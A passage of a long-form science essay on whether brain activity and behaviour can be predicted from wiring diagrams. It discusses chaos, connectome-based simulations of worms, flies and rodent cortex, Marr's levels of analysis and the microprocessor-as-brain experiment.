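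The random release of neurotransmitter also matters for prediction in principle, because it depends on the movements of small numbers of molecules. If grade 3 knowledge includes the strength of every synapse but not the position of every molecule, even an ideal predictor could give only the probability that a particular synapse will transmit a particular spike. Chaos then spreads the effects of whether it transmits through the network. An ideal predictor that also knew the molecules' positions would do better, unless the laws governing them contain chance.

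In the most recent test, Ribeiro, Vakili and colleagues (2026, *Critical scaling of novelty in the cortex*) used light to make one neuron at a time fire extra spikes in awake mice, usually no more than seven, while a microscope recorded 100 to 300 neighbours. About 15% of the neighbours fired more within 132 milliseconds, and fewer than 1% fired less. Doubling the number of extra spikes raised the neighbours' response by only about a fifth.

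Ribeiro's team also used a computer program to identify which of up to ten neurons they had stimulated, given only the neighbours' activity. It was right about 60% of the time, compared with 10% to 25% for guessing. London's team had argued that cortical activity cannot retain information about which extra spike disturbed it. The newer result shows that it does retain this information, but only briefly, since the program's accuracy fell soon after the stimulation ended. The early effects of a small disturbance are therefore partly predictable. But the mice were resting, and the team needed 100 to 150 repetitions per neuron to establish the effects.

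Small disturbances may also spread widely. In the simulation of 3.5 million neurons described in *Multi-scale spiking network model of human cerebral cortex*, adding one spike in the visual cortex changed the spiking in every modelled area in less than 50 milliseconds.

### Weather and climate

A chaotic system can still be predictable in some respects. We can forecast that July in Paris will be warmer than January, even though we can't forecast whether it will rain there on a particular day next July. Similarly, when we apply the doubling rule to almost any starting number, the result is above 0.5 in about half of all steps over the long run, and we can know this without measuring the starting number.

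Networks of neurons can have predictable statistics too. In Engelken's simulations, the firing rates stayed the same whether or not the network was chaotic. A network's computation can also stay stable when its spikes do not. *Causal Inference and Explaining Away in a Spiking Network* describes a model that infers the causes of its input. Very weak noise noticeably shifted the model's spike times but had almost no effect on the accuracy of its inferences. Noise 30 times stronger changed the whole pattern of activity, but the errors rose only modestly.

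Small differences may have little effect on a function when many neurons contribute to it, because their separate fluctuations mostly cancel, as in a long run of coin tosses. Some functions also remove differences, as a Hopfield network does when it restores a damaged pattern.

Predicting what a particular person will do on a particular occasion is more like forecasting the weather, though. Chaos prevents such a prediction only if the behaviour depends on the details that chaos makes unpredictable.

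### Forecasting a worm from other worms

Brennan and Proekt (2019), in *A quantitative model of conserved macroscopic dynamics predicts future motor commands*, predicted individual events in *C. elegans* without predicting the activity of every neuron. They used recordings of about 100 neurons in each of five worms. The worms could not move, so the events were motor commands to crawl forward, back up or turn, which earlier researchers had inferred from the neurons' activity.

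Only 15 neurons could be identified in all five worms, and most of these behaved differently from worm to worm, although the worms were genetically identical. One neuron, RIML, had a consistent pattern of activity within each worm during backward crawling, but the average of the five patterns resembled none of them. When Brennan and Proekt used the average neural activity of four worms to detect when the fifth began to crawl backward, they did no better than chance.

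They then found that the activity of the whole group followed the same two loops over time in every worm, one mostly for forward crawling and one mostly for backward. Their model reduced the nervous system's state to two variables, which loop it was on and how far around it had gone. The model used these variables and some randomness to simulate what would happen next.

The model was tested on another study's recordings of 11 different worms, which had only 8 to 13 identified neurons in common with recordings of the first group. It predicted the average time until a worm would switch from backward to forward crawling, up to 30 seconds ahead. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.74 with the observed times and were better than predictions based only on how long worms usually spend backing up.

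This is strong evidence that some forecasts hold despite large differences between individual neurons, because the model was tested on worms that were not used to build it. But it doesn't show that knowing how neurons work is enough to predict what a brain does, because Brennan and Proekt built the model from recordings of active neurons and did not derive the loops from the cells' properties or wiring. The forecasts are also averages for each position on a loop, so they don't give exactly when a particular worm will turn. eLife's *Why a brain is more than the sum of its parts* suggests that researchers might model the human brain in the same way, without knowing the activity of every neuron, but that would be a large step from an immobilised worm with a few kinds of movement.

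The model's predictions were least certain where the two loops come close together. There, small random influences could send the activity around either loop, and Brennan and Proekt suggest that this is where the worm's nervous system makes a decision. The switching between loops may not be truly random, however. According to *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics*, a chaotic network with entirely fixed rules can also reproduce its statistics.

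### Forecasts that chaos does and does not rule out

If a brain is chaotic, nobody will be able to forecast every spike for long, because each extra fraction of a second requires a much more precise measurement. Weather forecasters deal with the same problem by measuring again and restarting the forecast, which would be much harder with a brain. In Engelken's networks, chaos created new uncertainty at a rate proportional to the number of neurons, so a larger brain would need more new measurements every second.

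Chaos doesn't rule out forecasts of firing rates, rhythms or stable functions such as recalling a well-learned name. Some choices are predictable too. Someone who always lends money to his friends will probably do so again, despite small differences in which neurons fire. But if he is equally inclined to lend or refuse, a few spikes might decide the matter. This is plausible because *Single spikes drive sequential propagation and routing of activity* cites experiments on rats and mice in which stimulating a single cortical neuron affected behaviour. In such a case, a forecaster with nearly perfect knowledge of his brain might be able to say only that the odds were about even.

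## Predictions from wiring tested in the worm, the fly and the mouse

Chaos limits how far ahead researchers can forecast exact spikes, but it doesn't stop them from predicting which neurons will respond when they stimulate one, or whether sugar will make a fly extend its mouthparts. Researchers have tested simulations that make such predictions against living worms and flies. None of the simulations used wiring alone, because they also had to specify how each cell responds to input, how strongly each synapse acts and whether it excites or inhibits. A connectome supplies little of this information, so how to interpret a simulation's success or failure depends on where the modellers got the rest.

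### Stimulating a worm's neurons one at a time

Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, engineered worms whose neurons contain one protein that light activates and another that glows more brightly when the neuron is active. They held each worm still, stimulated one neuron every 30 seconds with a laser, and recorded how the others responded. By combining recordings from 113 worms, they measured 23,433 ordered pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of all possible pairs in the head.

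In 1,310 of these pairs, or 6%, stimulating one neuron reliably changed the activity of the other. Randi's team calls such pairs functionally connected. The two neurons need not share a synapse, because the signal can pass through other neurons. The criterion was strict, so 6% is a lower bound. Neurons that share a synapse were more likely to be functionally connected, and a response became less likely with more steps between the two neurons in the wiring diagram. But for many pairs that share a synapse, the team confidently ruled out a functional connection.

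Because a signal can take many routes at once, a fair test of the connectome has to include all of them. The team therefore simulated the network. They took the strength of each connection from its number of synapses, its sign (excitatory or inhibitory) from the genes that the cells express, and the cells' response speeds from common modelling assumptions. They then stimulated the simulated neurons and compared the predicted responses with the measured ones. The usual measure of agreement is

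$$R^2 = 1-\frac{\sum (y-\hat y)^2}{\sum (y-\bar y)^2}$$

Here y is the measured response of a pair, ŷ is the predicted response and ȳ is the average measured response of all the pairs. A perfect model scores 1, and guessing the average for every pair scores 0. The wiring-based model scored below 0, so its predictions of response size were worse than that constant guess. Pairs with large predicted responses did tend to have larger measured ones, but some pairs responded strongly when the model predicted almost no response.

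Wrong connection strengths or signs could have caused this. For example, a neuron called AFD can inhibit its partner AIY with the neurotransmitter glutamate, but in a living worm it excites AIY by releasing a neuropeptide. So the team fitted the strength and sign of every existing connection to the measurements, without adding connections that the wiring diagram lacks. The agreement improved but was still poor. Either the equations were too simple, or some signals travelled outside the synapses in the diagram.

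### Signals outside synapses

Neurons package neuropeptides, and some other neuromodulators such as dopamine, in small containers called dense-core vesicles. When a neuron releases these molecules outside its synapses, they can drift to cells it doesn't touch. Randi's team repeated the experiment in 18 worms with a mutation in the *unc-31* gene that impairs this release. The mutation should leave most signalling through ordinary synapses intact, and many functional connections remained. But a smaller proportion of pairs were functionally connected in the mutants, and their responses agreed better with the wiring-based model, although the agreement was still poor.

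The neuron RID shows the effect most clearly. It makes only a few weak synapses onto other neurons, and the model predicted that stimulating it would have no effect on the neuron types URX, ADL and AWB. All three responded strongly in ordinary worms, but weakly or not at all in the mutants. All three also have receptors for neuropeptides that RID makes. The shortest routes from RID to these cells through the wiring take two or three steps, and each relies on a synapse with a single contact that appears in only one of four published connectomes. Synapses therefore seem unlikely to account for the response.

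The team also searched for pairs that were functionally connected in ordinary worms but not in the mutants, and found 53. These pairs probably communicate entirely outside synapses. They make up 4% of the 1,310 functional connections, but this is also a lower bound, because the search would have missed pairs that communicate both through synapses and outside them. The neuropeptides acted within a second of the stimulation, about as quickly as ordinary neurotransmitters, according to The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site.

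The engineered worms in these experiments crawled at 0.02 to 0.03 millimetres a second even when free to move, compared with 0.15 for ordinary worms, so their signalling might differ as well.

For *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* (2023), Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues mapped where neuropeptide signals could travel in the worm. A laboratory screen of more than 55,000 combinations of neuropeptide and receptor had shown which neuropeptides activate which receptors. Gene expression records showed which neurons make each neuropeptide and receptor, and electron microscopy showed where each neuron's fibres run. The team drew a connection from one neuron to another if the first makes a neuropeptide that activates a receptor on the second at a low concentration, and if their fibres run close enough together.

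Neuropeptides connect 34% of the possible pairs of neurons on this "wireless" map if they travel only within a bundle of nerve fibres, and 44% if they can travel throughout a region of the body, such as the head. Synapses connect only 2.5% of the pairs. The CAN neurons have no chemical synapses but have many neuropeptide connections with the rest of the nervous system. One type of neuron can signal to another through as many as 18 different pairings of neuropeptide and receptor.

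The map shows only which signals are possible. A neuron that makes a neuropeptide may not be releasing it, and a receptor may have little effect on the cell at that moment. Telling which signals are acting takes grade 3 knowledge, as with the worm's response to the pheromone.

### Fitting the real wiring to the responses

Randi's senior colleague Andrew Leifer and his group later got much better predictions from the same connectome, as they described in *Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans*. Their model is a noisy linear one. In its simplest form, such a model calculates the activity x of all the neurons at the next moment from their activity now:

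$$x(t+1) = A\,x(t) + \text{stimulation} + \text{noise}$$

Each number in table A is the influence of one neuron on another. The group allowed a number to be nonzero only where the connectome has a synapse between the two neurons, and fitted those numbers to recordings of the worm's responses to stimulation.

One neuron can affect another even if the entry for that pair in A is zero. Suppose neuron 1 influences neuron 2 with a strength of 0.5, and neuron 2 influences neuron 3 with a strength of 0.4. Stimulating neuron 1 then changes neuron 3 by 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 two steps later, even though no synapse joins them. The fitted model explained many responses between unconnected neurons as signals that passed through intermediate cells.

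The group tested the model on worms whose data they had not used to fit it. Worms differ, so even an ideal model could not match new worms perfectly. The group therefore compared the model's accuracy with the limit set by how reproducible the responses were, and the model reached 92% of that limit. Models with a scrambled connectome and the same number of permitted connections did much worse. Allowing connections beyond those in the connectome did not improve the predictions.

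This appears to contradict the 2023 result, in which fitting the strengths and signs did not produce good agreement, but the two studies fitted different models and measured success differently. The 2023 score compared the sizes of responses without allowing for how much they vary between worms, while the later score measured how close the model came to the limit set by that variation. The later result is good evidence that the wiring strongly constrains how signals travel, but not that the wiring alone is enough, because the model needed recordings of the worm's responses to set the strengths. By using recordings this way, the later study tested on real data the approach that Beiran and Litwin-Kumar studied in simulated networks.

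The model also leaves the importance of neuropeptides unclear. Since it reproduced most responses with synapses alone, signalling outside them may account for a small fraction of the total. Matthew Creamer, who worked on the model, said in The Transmitter's *Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery* that "for any individual connection it may be very important". He added that differences between worms could hide some of it.

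Simple summaries of the wiring still predict function badly. In *Diverging Network Architecture of the C. elegans Connectome and Signaling Network* (2025), Leifer's group compared the wiring diagram with the map of functional connections. In most of the brain, the groups of neurons that are densely wired together were not the groups that respond together. Only two of the most highly connected neurons, or hubs, were the same in both networks, a pair called AVEL and AVER. So counting connections will probably pick out the wrong neurons as important, even though a model that follows signals along every route can make good predictions from the same connections.

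Modellers who want to reproduce the worm's behaviour have also had to add recordings of neural activity to the wiring. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* describes a model of switching between forward and backward crawling that simulates 15 neurons. The connectome determines which connections exist and the relative strengths of the gap junctions, but the modellers estimated the strengths and signs of the chemical synapses from 22 recordings. They also took the input from 112 other neurons directly from recordings. The model therefore predicts the activity of 15 neurons given the activity of most of their partners.

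### Reading and simulating the fly's wiring

Some successful predictions in the fly came from reading the wiring diagram, without any simulation. Kyllmann and Keesey describe one about Dm3 neurons in the visual system. Researchers had thought that the fibres of these cells were scattered at random, but the connectome showed three subtypes, each with fibres that run along a different axis of the eye's hexagonal grid. Researchers predicted from the connections between Dm3 cells and three other types of neuron that Dm3 cells help to detect shapes and edges, and recordings from living flies later confirmed this. The connectome also showed that two subtypes of another type of neuron have opposite connections to two groups of cells that respond to fly-sized objects, which suggested a switch between the groups. Researchers then found that aggressive behaviour depends on this switch.

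In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues simulated the brain of an adult female fly, with about 127,000 neurons. Each neuron is a leaky integrate-and-fire unit that follows the equation given earlier, with an input g in place of R·I. All the neurons have the same resting voltage of −52 millivolts, threshold of −45 millivolts and time constant of 20 milliseconds. The input g fades with a time constant of 5 milliseconds. When a spike arrives, g rises by 0.275 millivolts for every synapse in the connection if the sending cell is probably excitatory, and falls by the same amount if it is probably inhibitory.

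These numbers determine how many synapses a connection needs to make a resting neuron spike. The input g fades before the voltage can catch up, so the voltage rises by only about 16% as much as g. A resting neuron needs a rise of 7 millivolts to spike, so about 160 excitatory synapses, or 7 / (0.16 × 0.275), have to be active almost at once. Fewer are needed if they are active repeatedly.

According to Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Shiu's team took nearly all these values from earlier fly models and recordings. They set the exception, the effect of one synapse, so that sugar would activate the motor neuron that extends the mouthparts. Changing it by 30% made little difference. They then activated taste and touch neurons in the model to predict which other neurons contribute to feeding and grooming,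 and experiments on living flies confirmed most of the predictions.

This is perhaps the hardest result in flies and worms for a strict defender of premise 3 to explain. The researchers used wiring, predicted neurotransmitters and a few parameters that were the same for every cell, and correctly identified neurons that drive particular actions. But the pathways involved are short, run from senses to muscles, and are more like reflexes than decisions.

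Simulations of the fly's nerve cord have also produced a walking rhythm, first with the full network and then with a circuit of only 148 neurons. In *ApproxBrain*, Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues (2026) retested the smaller circuit with 32 new random sets of cell properties, and it kept its rhythm every time. Apart from the neurons that receive the stimulus and those that drive the muscles, the circuit contains only three cells, and removing any one of them stopped the rhythm. Unlike in the full network, the rhythm reportedly does not speed up or slow down with the strength of the stimulus. Mahdavi's team stresses that its results describe a simulator, not what a fly needs in order to walk.

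### Training the connectome to see motion

Lappalainen and colleagues obtained the properties that a connectome lacks in a different way, by training a network on a task. They modelled 64 types of cell in the fly's visual system, and took from the connectome which types connect, at what positions and through how many synapses. They set the remaining properties, such as how quickly each type of cell responds and how strong one synapse is, by training the network to detect how each part of the image was moving in film clips. The training did not use recordings of neurons.

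The team then compared the activity of individual cell types with published measurements, and the model agreed with 26 studies. This is impressive because the researchers had adjusted the model only to detect motion, not to reproduce the cells' responses. The model worked partly because cells of the same type share their properties. Liu, who later tested the model, counts 734 adjusted numbers for more than 45,000 neurons.

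Lappalainen's team trained 50 versions of the network on the task, and they did not all work in the same way. T4c cells preferred one direction of motion in one group of versions and the opposite direction in another, although the groups' average errors were almost identical (5.297 and 5.316). At most one of these groups can resemble the fly. A researcher who knew only the wiring and the task would have had little reason to choose between them, but a single recording from a T4c cell could be enough to rule one out.

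Some of the same researchers have extended this approach to movement. At the Society for Neuroscience meeting in November 2026, they presented a model that joins the fly's connectome to a simulated body (reported in 许, 2026). They connected each of 96 leg muscles to the motor neurons that contract it, and thousands of bristles and other sensors to the neurons that carry their signals. When they prompted the simulated fly to walk left or right, a group of neurons running from the brain to the nerve cord became active in patterns similar to those in living flies. Activating these neurons while the simulated fly walked forward made it turn.

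### An untrained fly in a simulated body

Machine learning can make many different networks perform a task, so Minnick's team used no training, to find out how much the wiring contributes. They built a network of 172,433 neurons and 35.7 million synapses from a connectome of one female fly's brain and nerve cord. They kept every value from Shiu's model and connected the network to a simulated body with two fixed rules. One rule turned smells and approaching objects into activity in the sensory neurons, and the other turned activity in the motor neurons into walking.

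Twenty simulated flies, which differed in their random input and starting conditions, searched nine arenas for 32 sources of odour hidden behind walls.

| Version of the fly | Average number of sources reached, out of 32 |
|---|---|
| Real wiring | 30.25 |
| Rewired control | 5.80 |
| Mushroom body removed | 3.45 |
| Random walk at the fly's speed | 2.20 |

The fly reached 95% of the sources with the real wiring and 18% with the rewired control, although every neuron in the control kept the number and signs of its connections. The fly also needed its senses. When the researchers replayed the leg commands from a successful run with the fly initially turned by 30 degrees, it reached an average of 2% of the sources in an arena, compared with 94% when it could respond to what it sensed.

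But the network did less than these figures suggest, because the body's rule for turning already compared the smell on the left with the smell on the right. The rule multiplied the difference by one number, the valence, which the researchers calculated from the output neurons of the mushroom body. The fly turned towards the smell if the valence was positive and away from it if the valence was negative. The valence was 1.41 with the real wiring and only 0.11 with the rewired control.

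The researchers then fixed the valence at 1.44 whatever the network did. In a test with three sources, flies without a mushroom body now found all three, and rewired flies found 2.55 on average. So the wiring mainly supplied a signal that the smell was attractive, which a constant could replace. The experiment shows that this signal depends on the exact wiring, but not that the wiring computes how to steer. Minnick's team says the rules limit what the test can show.

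### What the failed pathways lacked

Before putting the network in a body, Minnick's team tested 15 pathways whose function biologists already knew from experiments. They activated the neurons at the start of each pathway and checked whether the right neurons responded at the other end. To pass, a pathway also had to stop working in the rewired control. The team wrote down the criteria in advance. Seven of the 15 pathways passed without any change to the model.

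| Result | Pathways | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Seven passed | Sugar extends the mouthparts; bitter taste prevents this; approaching objects activate the escape neuron (two tests); two kinds of steering neuron; grooming with the front legs | |
| One passed after a change | The escape neuron activates a jump muscle's motor neuron | Gap junctions |
| Two passed only with background activity | A third kind of steering neuron; a neuron for forward walking, but with the opposite effect to the one expected | Ongoing activity |
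| One passed in part | A neuron for backward walking | A way to tell which direction the legs would move |
| Four failed | Sugar on the legs; one type of detector for approaching objects, acting alone; a retreat pathway; detectors of fly-sized objects | Various, including too few synapses |

The escape neuron, called the giant fiber, has only 13 chemical synapses onto the jump muscle's motor neuron, about 0.5% of that neuron's input. In a living fly, gap junctions also join the two cells, but the connectome does not include them. The motor neuron began to respond once the researchers added a connection equivalent to 104 synapses on each side, and at 208 it followed the giant fiber spike for spike. Nobody could have predicted this jump from the chemical synapses alone.

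The model has a different problem with steering neurons. In a walking fly, a neuron called DNa02 turns the animal towards its own side by shortening the strides of the legs on that side. In the model, nothing is active until it is stimulated, so DNa02 had no activity to reduce and instead increased activity on its own side. That met the criterion, which required only a stronger response on the correct side, but it would turn the simulated fly the wrong way. When the researchers gave every neuron weak random input, DNa02 did reduce activity on its own side, though the reduction narrowly missed their threshold. This input also weakened the response to sugar so much that it no longer passed.

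So some of the missing knowledge is grade 3, about the state of the brain. The gap junctions are grade 2 knowledge missing from existing maps of the fly, and a more complete map would presumably fix that failure.

The team also found a rough rule for when the synapse count is enough. Among the tested pathways onto identified neurons, every one that supplied at least 2% of the neuron's input synapses could work at some level of stimulation, while the seven that supplied 0.03% or less did not work. The boundary depends on the synapse strength used in the model, so it may not hold in real flies, but researchers can test it.

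The model handled smells worst. In a living fly, 5% to 10% of the Kenyon cells in the mushroom body respond to a given smell, but in the model 68% did. Two different smells activated nearly the same cells, and the activity continued after the smell had gone. The model treated one class of neurons as strongly exciting its targets through chemical synapses, while in the fly much of this excitation passes through gap junctions. It also treated a neuron called APL, which inhibits Kenyon cells in a living fly, as excitatory, because the software that predicts neurotransmitters from images had mislabelled it. Correcting APL alone did not solve the problem, but reducing the synapses from the excitatory class to 15% of their original strength brought the share of active Kenyon cells to about 7%.

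The correction changed what the fly learned. When a simulated dopamine signal weakened some of the Kenyon cells' output synapses while the fly smelled an odour, the fly afterwards avoided that odour. In the uncorrected network, the dopamine signal had almost the same effect without the odour, because the Kenyon cells were active anyway. After the correction, the fly avoided the odour only if the two had occurred together. The uncorrected network had therefore produced avoidance without learning to associate the odour with the dopamine signal.

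### When the comparison favours the real wiring

Comparisons between real wiring and rewired controls, including those in Minnick's study, depend on what researchers assume about properties that nobody has measured. Liu shows that some advantages of real wiring in the fly's heading circuit and mushroom body disappear under different assumptions, and explains how an apparent advantage can arise even when wiring makes no difference.

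Suppose we test two wirings under four settings of the cells' properties. The real wiring scores 0.9, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.5, and the rewired one scores 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5. Both average 0.7. But a modeller who keeps only the settings that make the real network work will keep the first and third, where it scores 0.9. The rewired network averages 0.7 under those two settings, so the real wiring seems better by 0.2. Liu recommends tuning each wiring separately, and then allowing only settings that agree with independent measurements of the animal.

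He measured this bias by taking two shuffled networks, labelling one "real" and tuning the settings to suit it. Neither could have a true advantage, but the one labelled "real" scored higher on average in all six kinds of comparison. In one comparison for the heading circuit, this bias was 0.18, while the apparent advantage of the true wiring was 0.42.

Liu also tested the trained visual system with the position of every connection reversed. This turns the whole network upside down, so it should work nearly as well if the part that reads its output is adjusted to match. The original network had an error of 5.25, and the reversed one could reach 5.36. But with the settings tuned to the original wiring, the reversed network's error was 7.01. Scrambling the positions destroys the cells' response patterns, yet the scrambled network's error was only 5.74. The test ranked the nearly equivalent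 network below the damaged one for all 50 trained versions of the model, and retraining for a limited time did not correct the order.

This does not show that Minnick's result is wrong. Minnick's team used the same cell properties for the real and rewired versions, and Shiu's team had chosen the one tuned value on a different fly's brain. Still, that value was chosen to make real wiring work, and the rewired network's mushroom body was almost silent in the arena. Stronger synapses might have made it active, and the published comparison cannot rule this out. The objection applies less to the worm model from Leifer's group, because the group also trained the scrambled version.

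Real wiring does not always perform better than randomised wiring. In *Benchmarking the Connectomes of Caenorhabditis elegans within the Reservoir Computing Framework*, Nichele (2026) used worm connectomes as fixed networks and trained only a small part that reads their output. On benchmark tasks, randomised networks often did better than the real ones, and the results depended heavily on how the connectome had been measured and where the input entered. A worm's nervous system did not evolve for these tasks, so the results are weak evidence about how well its wiring suits a worm. But they do show that any claim that real wiring performs better has to specify the task and the setup.

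### Simulating pieces of rodent cortex

No one has a complete wiring diagram of a mouse's brain, so simulations of the mammalian cortex have had to infer most of the wiring as well as the physiology. The best-known attempt is the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss programme led by the neuroscientist Henry Markram. In 2015 it published a reconstruction of a third of a cubic millimetre of cortex from a young rat, with about 31,000 neurons of 207 types. Nolte's team used this model when it made two runs diverge by adding one spike.

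The project's researchers had recorded from cells and traced their branching shapes. They filled the simulated tissue with copies of these cells, found the places where one cell's branches came close enough to another's to form a synapse, and discarded candidate synapses until the number of contacts matched measurements. They relied on the idea that a neuron's shape limits which others it can reach. Michael Reimann, who worked on the reconstruction, still argued in *The structure-function relationship in cortical networks* (The Transmitter, 2026) that shape strongly constrains wiring.

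The 2015 team reported that the model reproduced a range of experiments on slices of cortex and on living animals without further tuning. Its activity also switched abruptly from synchronised bursts to irregular firing when they changed the level of calcium around the cells. But the researchers had to assume many things, including that cells of the same type are interchangeable and that synapses they had never measured follow the same rules as those they had. The model also doesn't perform a task, so a match with recorded activity doesn't show that it processes touch as a rat does.

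In 2014, before the reconstruction appeared, hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter warning that the Human Brain Project, a much larger European programme that Markram had helped to found, was too narrow in its approach and likely to miss its goals. Many of them thought it was premature to build a large simulation while so little was known about how brains compute.

Researchers used a later version of the rat model, with 4.2 million neurons and 14.2 billion synapses, to test how well the shape of neurons predicts their wiring. The model reproduced which cells one class of inhibitory neuron contacts. For two other classes, shape and position were not enough, and the researchers had to add rules about the cells' preferred partners. This supports the claim in premise 2 that connections are specific, since these cells connect selectively to the neighbours they could reach.

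In 2020 the Allen Institute in Seattle published a model of the mouse's primary visual cortex with about 230,000 neurons. Its researchers built the model from published measurements of cells and connections, then adjusted the synaptic strengths until the activity resembled recordings from awake mice. A version with branching neurons and a version with simple point-like neurons produced similar distributions of firing rates, so the detail inside each cell mattered less than the strengths of the connections, at least for reproducing those distributions.

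In 2025 the MICrONS consortium published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex with about half a billion synapses, together with recordings from many of the same neurons. People had checked only a small fraction of the cells by hand. Even a perfect map would leave gaps because, according to The Transmitter's report on the worm studies, mice seem to have many silent synapses, which are visible under a microscope but transmit no signals.

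Computing power is becoming less of an obstacle. In November 2025, researchers from the Allen Institute and Japan used the supercomputer Fugaku to simulate the whole mouse cortex, with about 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses in 86 areas. Simulating one second of activity took about half a minute. They based the wiring on statistics about how cell types and areas connect, not on a map of a particular mouse's brain. They presented the work as a demonstration of scale and speed and did not claim to predict what any mouse would do.

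## Predicting a brain and understanding it

Even if a simulation as large as the one on Fugaku correctly predicted what a particular mouse would do next, the researchers might still not understand the mouse's brain, according to premise 5. Whether this claim is right depends on what understanding requires beyond prediction.

### Three achievements that can come apart

A forecast gives what will happen, and an explanation gives the causes of something that did happen. Understanding something means grasping how it works well enough to reason about new cases. Each of the three can occur without the others, but they often occur together. For example, Hodgkin and Huxley's equations predicted and explained the shape of a spike, and anyone who follows the flow of sodium into the neuron and potassium out of it understands why a spike rises and falls.

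For a thousand years, astronomers predicted the positions of the planets well with a system that put the earth in the middle and used epicycles, small circles whose centres move along larger ones. The system was wrong about what moved the planets, and it was no help with anything outside astronomy.

An explanation can also come without prediction or understanding. A computer can log every step that led to a program's crash. The log is a complete record of the causes, but it doesn't show when the next crash will happen, and it may run to millions of lines, too many for anyone to understand.

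It is more familiar to understand how a system works without being able to predict what it will do or explain a particular outcome. Anyone who has looked closely at a lottery drum understands how it picks a ball, but cannot predict the draw or explain afterwards why ball 17 came out instead of ball 23.

The Transmitter essay *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* treats understanding as compression. A good theory packs many observations into a few statements or equations that people can run in their heads. On this view, a simulation with billions of adjustable numbers gives nobody an understanding of the brain, however well it predicts. But a computer could meet Jain and Lichtman's definition of understanding, which rests on simulating a circuit and predicting the effects of interfering with it. Premise 5 is therefore close to true by definition for one side and close to false for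 the other, and the two could disagree about it while agreeing about brains.

### What a shop till computes

In his 1982 book *Vision*, the neuroscientist David Marr argued that a device that processes information must be understood at three levels: what it computes and why, what procedure it uses, and what hardware carries out that procedure.

The first level concerns a shop till's job, which is to add prices, and the reasons it adds them instead of multiplying them. For example, a free item should leave the bill unchanged, but multiplying by its price of zero would reduce the whole bill to zero.

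The second level is the procedure. To add 47 and 38, a till can work column by column: 7 and 8 make 15, so it writes 5 and carries 1, then 4, 3 and 1 make 8, which gives 85. It can do the same in binary, where 101111 plus 100110 makes 1010101. Or it can start at 47 and count up 38 times. All three procedures give the same total.

The third level is the hardware, such as cogs or transistors. Either can carry out more than one of these procedures, so someone who knows the procedure still has to look inside to find out which hardware is there.

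Working upwards from the hardware is harder. For example, one kind of electronic part has two inputs and one output, and its output voltage is high only when both inputs are high.

| Input A | Input B | Output | Reading if high means 1 | Reading if low means 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | 0, 0 gives 0 | 1, 1 gives 1 |
| low | high | low | 0, 1 gives 0 | 1, 0 gives 1 |
| high | low | low | 1, 0 gives 0 | 0, 1 gives 1 |
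| high | high | high | 1, 1 gives 1 | 0, 0 gives 0 |

If a high voltage stands for 1, the part computes "and", because it outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. If a low voltage stands for 1, the same part computes "or". A complete physical description of the part fits both readings, and which one is right depends on how the rest of the till uses the voltage.

The rest of the till is hardware too, and someone who could examine all of it, including the keys and the display, could work out what it computes. The example shows only that studying parts in isolation may not reveal the computation. Marr's own point was mostly about difficulty. According to Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues in *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* (2017), he thought it much harder to infer a procedure from neurons than to work it out by analysing the problem the nervous system has to solve. He compared studying perception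 through neurons alone to studying a bird's flight through its feathers alone.

Marr's top level assumes that brains compute something, which some researchers doubt. In The Transmitter's *Brains aren’t computational machines, so what are they?* (2026), the neuroscientists Luiz Pessoa and Xaq Pitkow and the philosopher Luis Favela debate whether brains compute.

### A microchip as a test animal

Nobody can check a method for understanding brains against the right answer, because nobody knows it. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) avoided this problem by applying the methods to something people do understand, the MOS 6502 microprocessor. The Apple I and the Commodore 64 used this chip, and the Atari games console used a nearly identical one.

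The chip fetches an instruction from memory and decodes it into signals that switch on the parts the instruction needs, such as the registers, which hold numbers, or the arithmetic unit, which adds them. It then repeats this cycle with the next instruction. A successful analysis would have produced something like this description.

Another team had already dissolved the chip's casing in acid, photographed the silicon and traced 3,510 transistors and the wires between them. Engineers know exactly how a transistor responds to its inputs, so this wiring was enough to simulate the chip perfectly, including the voltage on every wire. Jonas and Kording therefore had the equivalent of grade 3 knowledge of the chip and could predict its behavior completely before they began their analysis. They ran the first ten seconds of three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, with nobody playing.

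Jonas and Kording began by damaging a simulated microprocessor, a common method in neuroscience. They forced each transistor permanently on, one at a time, and checked whether each of three games still drew its first picture. In 1,560 cases all three games failed, in 200 cases two failed, and in 186 only one did. The rest made no difference. The transistors belong to general-purpose parts such as adders, and one seems specific to a game if only that game needs it before the first picture appears. A neuroscientist who didn't know this might conclude that the 186 include "Donkey Kong transistors".

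Next, Jonas and Kording tried tuning curves, which show how a neuron's firing rate depends on some feature of the world, such as the angle of a line. They counted each switch from off to on as a spike and plotted every transistor's rate against the brightness of the pixel the game had just drawn. A few transistors were strongly tuned to a particular brightness. They knew from the chip's design that the five they gave as examples had no direct connection with brightness. Both the brightness and the transistors' activity probably changed as the game moved from one stage to the next.

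The wiring diagram revealed a little more. An algorithm for finding cell types in connectomes grouped the transistors around three of the registers by their connections. One group held the transistors that store information from one clock tick to the next, and another controlled the registers. These groups are real in a sense, although the chip has only one physical kind of transistor. But the groups don't explain how the chip fetches and decodes instructions, and Jonas and Kording knew of no algorithm that could work out from them what the circuits do.

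Other methods also produced results without revealing the chip's design. The average activity of whole regions had rhythms much like those in brain recordings, but in the chip they are by-products of the computation. One method tests whether a region's past activity improves forecasts of another's. It correctly found that the registers influence the accumulator, which holds the result of a calculation, but when the chip was running Pitfall it missed the influence in the other direction. When Jonas and Kording reduced the activity of all 3,510 transistors to six underlying patterns, some followed the chip's clock and another followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory.

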